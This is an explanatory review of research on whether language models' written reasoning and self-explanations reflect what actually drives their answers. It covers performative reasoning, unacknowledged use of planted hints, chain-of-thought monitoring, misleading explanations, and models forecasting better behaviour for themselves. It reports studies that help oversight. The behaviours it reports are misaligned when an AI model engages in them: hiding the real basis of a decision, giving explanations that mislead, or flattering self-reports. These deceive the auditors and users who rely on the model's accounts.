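In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at each point in their reasoning. They used three methods: applying a probe to the model's activations, prompting the model to answer immediately, and having another model check whether the text so far indicated an answer.

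On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the reader could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe identified the answer before the model had written anything, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative* because it reads like deliberation over a question the model has already settled.

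On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate, as we would expect if the text contains the work that produces the answer. GPT-OSS-120B differed less between the two sets of questions and showed some performative reasoning even on the hard one.

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, as Darade and Thorat found with their digit-finding models. That is less of a worry here because the model itself could give its final answer early when forced to answer. The reader was told to name an answer only if the text indicated one, so part of its delay comes from that instruction. Reasoning written after the answer is settled can also be accurate. A person who is sure of an answer may still check the alternatives and describe that check accurately, but the description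 doesn't explain how they got the answer.

Some of the apparent hesitation was real. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation about twice as often in responses where the probe was not confident throughout as in those where it was. In one case, the model favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, an older version of the programming language, then noticed that the question concerned Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at the same time. Across many responses, however, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent timing between such remarks and shifts in the probe's prediction. A reader can take frequent backtracking as a sign of real uncertainty, but can't assume that "Wait, that's wrong" marks the moment when the model changed its answer.

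A hint can also influence a model before it writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes at that point to predict whether the model would use a hint, and that the probes predicted this as well as another model that read the entire reasoning.

Even when reasoning does affect the answer, readers can't easily tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by stopping a model before and after the step and letting it finish 50 times from each point. The importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original final answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup made no difference. A very similar sentence, about the coordinates of one point, raised the probability of the original answer from about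 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error.

Du and colleagues asked models to pick out the important steps in a piece of reasoning. The models did better than chance but far worse than the data would have allowed. Training a model for the task helped a good deal when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. A step can score zero on their measure of importance because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway, so a zero doesn't show that the model could have done without the idea.

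### From reasoning to decision, and from decision to action

A model acting as an agent turns its reasoning into a decision and then acts on that decision, and a mismatch can arise at either step. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated the two kinds of mismatch by having models play Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves.

For each move, a model wrote its chance of winning the hand (its *equity*) and the *pot odds*, which are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot would then contain. With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The model then restated a rule Wang had supplied: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Finally, it wrote its decision and a command to carry it out.

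Models nearly always did what they had decided. When Wang had them put the decision on a labelled line, the command did not match it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang used software to infer the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. These higher rates are unreliable because the software often picked up an action that the model had considered and rejected. The low rates are less impressive than they look, since the model wrote the decision and the command within a few lines of each other.

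The mismatch was between Haiku's reasoning and its decision. In one hand, it estimated its equity at 0.42 with pot odds of 0.167 and correctly restated the rule, which required a raise. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

Wang examined 653 of Haiku's moves that differed from a reference strategy and whose steps were all labelled. In 37.8% of them, the estimated equity was far from the true value. In 33.4%, the estimate was reasonable but the decision did not follow from the rule. The remaining 28.8% were close calls. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 8.4% of its comparable errors, so how often this happens differs between models.

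In 217 of the 218 cases where Haiku departed from the rule, it played more cautiously than the rule required, which would be very unlikely if it had simply been bad at comparing numbers. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on how weak a hand looked, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

So the rule that Haiku wrote down was only part of its strategy. Haiku was also cautious about hands that looked weak, and a reader could find some evidence of this in its remark about marginal strength, but not in the labelled rule. Because Wang supplied the rule, the experiment shows how a model departs from a given procedure but doesn't test whether it can describe one of its own. A bank should check whether each decision follows from the figures and limits in the reasoning, as well as whether its system carried out the decision.

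### When the task requires written reasoning

Several researchers argue that planted-hint tests make written reasoning look less trustworthy than it is, because the hints are so easy to use. A model can use a hint such as "the professor thinks it is A" without writing anything down. But if it cannot solve a problem without written steps, those steps have to appear somewhere in the text. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, distinguishing reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes one.

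METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested the argument with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It chose mathematics problems that the models always got wrong and whose answers were whole numbers, so that guessing was impractical. It then supplied clues that ranged from trivial to complicated. In one, two colleagues discuss a puzzle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and one of them mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, add 4, and recognise that 15 is the answer to the original problem.

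METR tested whether a clue required written reasoning by measuring how much probability the model gave to the correct reading when it had to answer immediately. Of the 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing, only three plausibly had reasoning that neither showed the model's main steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result depends on what METR counted as faithful. Under its relaxed definition, showing every major step was enough, even if the model misreported where the steps came from. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model could write that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7, then answer 23. This counts as faithful under the relaxed definition because the whole calculation is shown. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, reasoning was unreliable even for complicated clues. METR had also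 used an unnatural prompt to make models use the clues often enough to study. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that necessary steps appear in the text, but much weaker evidence about whether models report why they took those steps.

METR also gave the reasoning to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues, even though the reasoning often didn't mention them. Presumably it could detect that the reasoning didn't include enough working to solve such a hard problem. So reasoning that describes a strategy poorly can still be good evidence about it, at least for a reader who knows what real working should look like.

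Emmons and colleagues had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. One of their harder hints numbered the letters from A = 0 and gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. When the hints were simple, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than chance would explain, by between 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B) and 38 (GPT-5.5). When the hints needed calculation, the excess was at most 5 points. But models also followed the harder hints less often, perhaps because they could not decode them or did not try, so there were fewer cases in which a model could have hidden its use of a hint.

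Dhoot and Hao then measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode each hint, by comparing its accuracy with and without reasoning. If models reveal a hint because they need to write out the decoding, they should conceal it more often when they can decode it silently. Dhoot and Hao found little or no such relationship. Even when models could decode the hint silently, they left it out in less than 30% of the cases where they followed it. Dhoot and Hao suspect that training has made models inclined to write their reasoning out. Such a habit helps readers, but later training could change it, whereas a model that can't do a calculation internally has to write it out.

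The altered-reasoning tests support the basic claim of METR and of Emmons and colleagues. Lanham and colleagues, Jia and Mu, and Boppana and colleagues all found that answers depend more on the written reasoning when the task is harder for the model. Du and colleagues found that responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely outcome, while many responses to school problems contained none. But their geometry example shows that even when the reasoning is necessary, a reader may not recognise which step was decisive. Haiku's poker games show that a model can write out the right figures and then base its decision on something else.

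How difficult a task is also depends on the model. Most of the models that Dhoot and Hao tested needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing anything down, and the argument from necessity no longer applies to those tasks.

The bank can therefore trust the written reasoning most when the model has to work through a difficult problem, such as projecting an applicant's repayments over thirty years at several interest rates. An auditor can check those figures and test whether changing one of them changes the decision. A strong model can much more easily weigh a modest income against large debts, or associate a postcode with refusal. It can do either without writing out a step, so if the reasoning doesn't mention the postcode, that is poor evidence that the postcode didn't affect the decision.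 The auditor would learn more by changing the postcode and running the application again.

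## Do a model's explanations help predict what it will do next?

A bank that changes the postcode on an application and runs it again learns only how the model responds to that change. An explanation would be more useful if it helped the bank predict the model's decisions on applications nobody has tried. If the model writes that it declined someone because of large debts, a reader should be able to guess what it would do with smaller debts, or with the same debts in another district. Researchers measure this by having an observer make such guesses with and without the explanation.

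### Measuring what an explanation adds

Some tests of simulatability showed observers a model's explanation and counted how often they correctly predicted the model's behavior. But *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that observers may rely on what they already know about the world. For example, most people can guess without reading an explanation that a bank will turn down someone with enormous debts.

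Mayne and colleagues deal with this by having each observer predict twice. Both times, the observer sees the original case, the model's answer to it and a related case. Only the second time does the observer also see the explanation. If $A_0$ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

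Suppose observers get 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 right with them. Their errors fall from 30 to 21, so the NSG is 9/30, or 30%. A score of 100% means that observers got every prediction right with the explanations, and a negative score means that they did worse with the explanations than without them.

The result depends heavily on which related cases the tester picks. Changing one fact at a time can produce impossible people, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Cases that are too different don't test the explanation, because it doesn't cover them. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, an observer still can't predict whether it will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

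Mayne and colleagues therefore took most of their cases from real datasets and paired records that differed in at most two features. The models predicted whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would take up a savings product. A seventh dataset contained computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. The datasets provided 7,000 pairs in total. The 18 models ranged from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

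The observers were five language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar two-stage test with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

### How much the explanations helped

Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, an NSG of 34.7%. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

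Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining error. An observer who always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 91.0%, compared with 34.9% from the model's explanations.

Some of the gain came from explanations making observers less likely to predict a change when the model's answer stayed the same. Without explanations, observers made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases. The two strongest observers made it least often and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A skilled human auditor might also gain less than the headline figures suggest.

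For the Qwen models, the explanation given to the user was more useful to observers than the full reasoning text. This is compatible with Young's finding that thinking texts mention hints far more often than final answers do, because a long text can disclose more and still be harder to use. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanation 135, and only the explanation had to pick out what mattered.

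To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for both Gemini models and for the three best models in each of the other families.

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
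| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations consistently helped observers predict its behavior better than substitute explanations did, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. So most of what observers learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess most of what the participants reported without having read the file.

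The details specific to one model's explanation can still determine whether observers predict its answer correctly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet emphasised her low salary and junior post for her age and education. In the related case, the employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate education. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five observers predicted both models' answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

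### Explanations that point the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The share of explanations that met this definition ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition doesn't require the observers to have predicted correctly before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have merely failed to help.

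In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Opus cited a principle of "not taking active measures" that directly harm others, and GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders and changed nothing else, both models chose to swerve.

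In both versions, the models chose the outcome that killed the men, but a reader who believed either explanation would have predicted the opposite. Each model answered each version only once, so this pair of answers can't establish a stable preference.

Misleading explanations generally did not seem to be hiding bias. In the income task, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. In the breast cancer task, a change in radiation therapy raised the risk of a misleading explanation by 83%. Models may simply be poor at describing how they use some features that are relevant to the task.

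### Naming the smallest change that would alter the decision

An explanation can also contain a prediction. A bank's model might write that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's debts had been £5,000 lower. This is a *self-generated counterfactual*, and the bank can test it by lowering the debts by that amount and running the application again in a new conversation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such statements on three simple tasks. In one, seven models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. There were only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one and see exactly where its decisions changed. They could then compare the change given in its statement with the smallest change that would have altered its decision.

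When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the decision, the models nearly always named one that did. On the income task, they succeeded 97% of the time on average. But the changes were often far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it gave the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That answer is correct, but it doesn't show where o3's decision changes.

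When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. The models usually named a change too small to alter their decision. Across all three tasks, they found the smallest effective change only 14.9% of the time. An applicant who followed such advice might pay off £5,000 and still not get the loan.

Unstable decisions don't explain these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the changes that failed on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The arithmetic wasn't always too hard for the models either. When asked which of four cases was closest to a given one, o3 was always right and the two DeepSeek-R1 models were right at least 98% of the time.

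A better explanation comes from the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1 model. In 30 examples, the reasoning compared possible changes but never addressed what the model itself would decide, and it often described the decision as if another model would make it. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its behaviour in another conversation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) makes agreement between explanations and behaviour a training goal.

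Larger models do better at a related task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change the models' own verdicts. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. More capable models had no clear advantage in the 2025 experiments. The tasks may explain the difference, because replacing "terrible" with "great" is easier than locating a numerical threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not know the smallest edit that would have worked.

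Telling models to identify the key evidence before editing made their explanations less faithful, even though they looked better. The edits were smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important, but changed the models' verdicts less often. *Mind the Gap* likewise found that models' explanations of their classifications agree more with human judgement than with the models' actual reasoning.

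### Are the stated reasons enough to produce the answer?

An explanation is *sufficient* if it contains enough information to account for the answer. An explanation can mention a real influence and still be insufficient. For example, "I declined because of the debts" doesn't account for the decision if the model approves half the applicants with equally large debts.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test this by having a model answer a question and explain its answer. The model then writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation, and answers those too. If the explanation is sufficient, the new answers should match the original.

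The model writes the alternative inputs because whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs are possible. Suppose a bank's model declines applicants with large debts unless someone guarantees the loan. "Large debts" is a sufficient explanation for every refusal in a town where nobody has a guarantor, but not in a town where many applicants do. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation's sufficiency can change in this way whenever the explanation leaves any room for the answer to vary. Using inputs that are likely according to the model avoids judging its explanation against cases the explanation was never meant to cover.

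Even with this advantage, the explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its answers, which gives less reason to expect that explanations will become complete simply because models improve. The stated reasons may still be true, because a true reason can be insufficient. The test also depends on the model's skill at inventing inputs that fit the explanation.

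### Reports that follow the surrounding description

A model's account should not change if nothing relevant to it has changed. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, using models' reports about their own state, such as being stuck or under strain, rather than their reasons for decisions.

Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. At each step, they rated their distress from 1 (at ease) to 7. In some runs they could use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and returning them to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message saying the reset was complete.

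After models used the tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points at the next step, though the task was still impossible. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". Models might have chosen the tool when their ratings had peaked and would have fallen anyway, so Szeider offered a neutral status check in other runs. Ratings fell less after the status check in all four models, and not at all in Opus.

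The tool's description caused most of the drop in ratings, since they fell just as much when Szeider kept the description but made the reply neutral. Telling models to ignore such language and report only on the task did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok, while Opus stopped using the tool altogether.

The ratings were poor evidence of how the task was going, though they were not necessarily false. Szeider allows that the description might have changed something inside the models that they then reported correctly, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. A bank could run a similar check on explanations by telling its model that a "fairness filter" has been applied, without applying one. If the model stopped mentioning postcodes but its decisions stayed the same, its explanations would reflect what it had been told about the filter.

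### Useful on average, unreliable in a given case

Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 applicants, 90 because of their debts and 10 because of their postcode, but its explanations always cite debts. A reader who believes the explanations will make better predictions about the 90, and so probably better predictions overall. But the explanations are false for the other 10, which are the refusals an auditor most needs to find, and nothing in the text identifies them.

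In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast at the bank BNY. Eight recent models and model settings matched 100 invented clients to financial advisers and named the three of 18 client details that had influenced each choice most. The researchers then changed each detail on its own to see whether the choice changed. They also kept each detail and hid the other 17 to see whether the choice stayed the same.

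Across all clients, the details that models cited most often also tended to affect their choices most when changed (a correlation of 0.90). The explanations were much less accurate for individual clients. In about 58% of cases, on either measure, at least one detail the model hadn't named scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the three it had named. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it compares the best of 15 unnamed details with the worst of three named ones, and each score rests on at most three trials. GPT-5.4 made fewer of these omissions when it reasoned more, with the rate on the second measure falling from 76% of cases with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting.

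Averages also hide differences between subjects. In the 2026 tests by Mayne and colleagues, the NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so observers would have predicted its answers better without its explanations. A bank can't assume that a good overall score holds for loan decisions.

A model's stated confidence helps somewhat in telling good explanations from bad. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence in its answer, its explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 at medium confidence and 2.9 at low. The other commercial models mostly followed this pattern, but the smaller open models did not follow it consistently. High confidence doesn't guarantee that a particular explanation is right, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where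 safety is critical.

The tests also assume that asking a model for an explanation doesn't change its decision, but Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking can make a model's answers less accurate.

### Predicting without being grounded

The bank's model that always blames debts would give explanations that help observers but aren't grounded. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that no model's explanation of itself is grounded, because the model lacks access to the process behind its answer, a reason Herrewijnen and colleagues also give. Even if so, explanations could still predict behaviour, since the same weights produce both. Training that made a model rely heavily on job tenure could also make it likely to write about tenure.

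Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations help predict its behavior better than other models' explanations do, and they take this as evidence of privileged access. They found the advantage even in the Gemma models, which don't write separate reasoning that could account for it. But the other models were explaining their own decisions, which happened to match the first model's, and they had not studied its past decisions. The comparison shows that explanations reflect differences between models, but not that a well-informed outsider would do worse. A stricter test would give the outsider the model's past decisions, or ask the model for forecasts when it has no decision to explain.

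Accurate predictions also don't show that a model's explanation describes the steps it actually took. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 would still predict most of its answers to similar sums, because carrying and Haiku's real method usually give the same total.

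## Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Suppose a bank asks its model how often it would reverse a correct decision if a loan officer objected. The model writes that it would do so about a fifth of the time, and tests confirm this. The model may know something about itself, or it may have learned from its training text that AI assistants often give in to objections and assumed that it is typical. To find out which, the bank can ask an outsider, such as another model with the same information, to predict how often the first model would give in. If the outsider's prediction is just as accurate, the bank gained nothing by asking the model about itself. Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with observers for the same reason.

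The result depends on which outsider the model is compared with, since a poorly informed one will make any model seem to know itself. It also depends on the behaviour tested. If all models behave alike, an outsider can match even a model with perfect self-knowledge.

### Predicting one's own answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the first major test of this kind. They gave a model a prompt and asked about some feature of the answer it would give, such as its second letter, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without first writing out the answer or any reasoning. They then ran the same prompt in a separate conversation to see what the model answered.

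Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model, the outsider, on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on sets of prompts left out of the training.

| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
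|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't help the outsider much, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at 35.2% after about 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point.

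In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its answers changed, its predictions of them matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, so it was not just repeating what it had memorised about its earlier behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use *self-simulation*. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" internally and then report the "u". This would explain why models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Presumably, they can't compose the story before starting to write it.

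If this is how they do it, the result means little for accounts of strategy. Anyone who can run the model can get the answer directly, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and knowing that the answer will be "Fuji" doesn't explain why the model chose it. The advantage also disappeared for a behaviour that matters more to an auditor. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time.

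*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without fine-tuning, models did somewhat better overall on tasks about their own outputs than other models did (*p* = 0.021). The models predicted a particular word of their next answer, predicted which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it, identified which of five wordings of a question had produced an answer, and guessed a secret word from clues written by another copy of themselves. However, nearly every model scored above 90% on the secret-word task, and the comparison did not control for how similar the models were.

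### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model may predict its own answers well just by assuming that every model answers as it would. This assumption requires no introspection, and it will be right more often about the model itself than about a very different one. A nearly identical model could make the same assumption and predict the first model's answers equally well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore asked whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model.

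They used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, one grammatical and the other not, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. Then they calculated how well each model's replies matched its own direct preferences and those of every other model.

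A model's replies matched the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own preferences no better than those of nearly identical models. The same happened when the models chose between two ways to continue a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no right continuation. Restricting the analysis to the largest models made no difference.

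Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's team may have found an advantage because it trained models to predict themselves and didn't control for similarity. A near-twin trained on the same record would settle this, but Binder's team did not include one. The grammar test also has weaknesses. Its questions are about English, so a model can answer them correctly without using its own probabilities. The correlation between replies and direct preferences also never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so an advantage would have been hard to detect.

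Song and colleagues made a similar comparison for sampling temperature in the paper where they proposed the stricter definition of introspection. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. When the temperature was clearly high or clearly low, they were no more accurate than chance, or than a different model shown the same request and sentence.

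Temperature is a poor test of self-knowledge, though, because it is a setting in the software that draws each token. A model might have access to the factors it weighs even if it can't access that setting.

### Forecasting behaviour in many situations

Auditors usually care less about one answer than about tendencies, such as how often a model lies or breaks a rule. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can forecast these tendencies by comparing forecasts with measured behaviour on nine evaluations. They used six small and mid-sized models and three stronger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They entered each stronger model twice, with reasoning on and off, for twelve entries in all.

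They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often a model did something in each. In the evaluation of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, a condition is an exam subject. The model answers a question correctly, the user insists on a different answer, and the measured rate is how often the model gives in. If $y_i$ is the measured rate in condition $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast, the score is the correlation

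$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. A model that knows it gives in more often on law than on physics can score well even if all its forecasts are too low. A model that forecasts the same rate everywhere scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this for sycophancy, forecasting 0% for every subject.

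Blandfort and Pawar also estimated the highest score a perfect forecaster could reach, given the noise in the measured rates. They left out cases where the behaviour was too noisy or hardly varied. They used one set of conditions to choose their prompts and another to score the forecasts, which they did once.

The table gives the average correlations. In the first column of figures, the model forecast its own rate from a description of the situation. In the second, it saw the exact test items. In the third, it saw the same items but forecast what capable AI agents in general would do.

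| Behaviour | Itself, from a description | Itself, from exact items | AI agents in general, from exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions such as loans | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Giving up a correct answer when a user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
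| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Passing the customer to a human agent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| **Average** | **0.04** | **0.24** | **0.28** |

Models' forecasts of their own behaviour were almost worthless when the models were given only a description. Seeing the exact items helped, but it helped about as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance.

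The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (correlation 0.35) than its own forecasts did. Averaging gives the group an advantage because it cancels out individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's forecasts at a time, the forecasts correlated 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others. In preliminary tests, models had seemed to know themselves better on two evaluations, forbidden tools and exam questions, but neither advantage persisted in the final test.

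Blandfort and Pawar also gave models their own measured rates in other conditions, which raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records. Sonnet might be better at reading data, so they had six models read one another's records. The models predicted no better from their own records (0.24) than from other models' (0.25).

How much these failures matter depends on how much there was to know about each model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this as

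$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest score that noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, for example, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to that model. The share was only about 4% for exam questions, since models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

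Both airline evaluations had a high share, and models did better on both when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because each score rests on only seven conditions and other models' averaged forecasts about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21). Models also saw only the start of each conversation with a customer, so they may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast.

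One result from Blandfort and Pawar is slightly more favourable to self-knowledge. After they controlled for the other models' behaviour, forecasts from the exact items still correlated weakly with the model's own behaviour (0.12), mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. They caution that reading the items well could produce this correlation without self-knowledge.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found a similar weakness using a text game in which players leave a room while others move objects around. Without written reasoning, the best recent models matched people at working out what a teammate knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising when they themselves had missed something and needed to ask. With written reasoning, several reached human level. But the missing knowledge belongs to a character the model plays, so the game doesn't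 test whether a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

### Flattery, size and training

Asking a model about itself changed its forecasts, mostly in its favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. For exam questions, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

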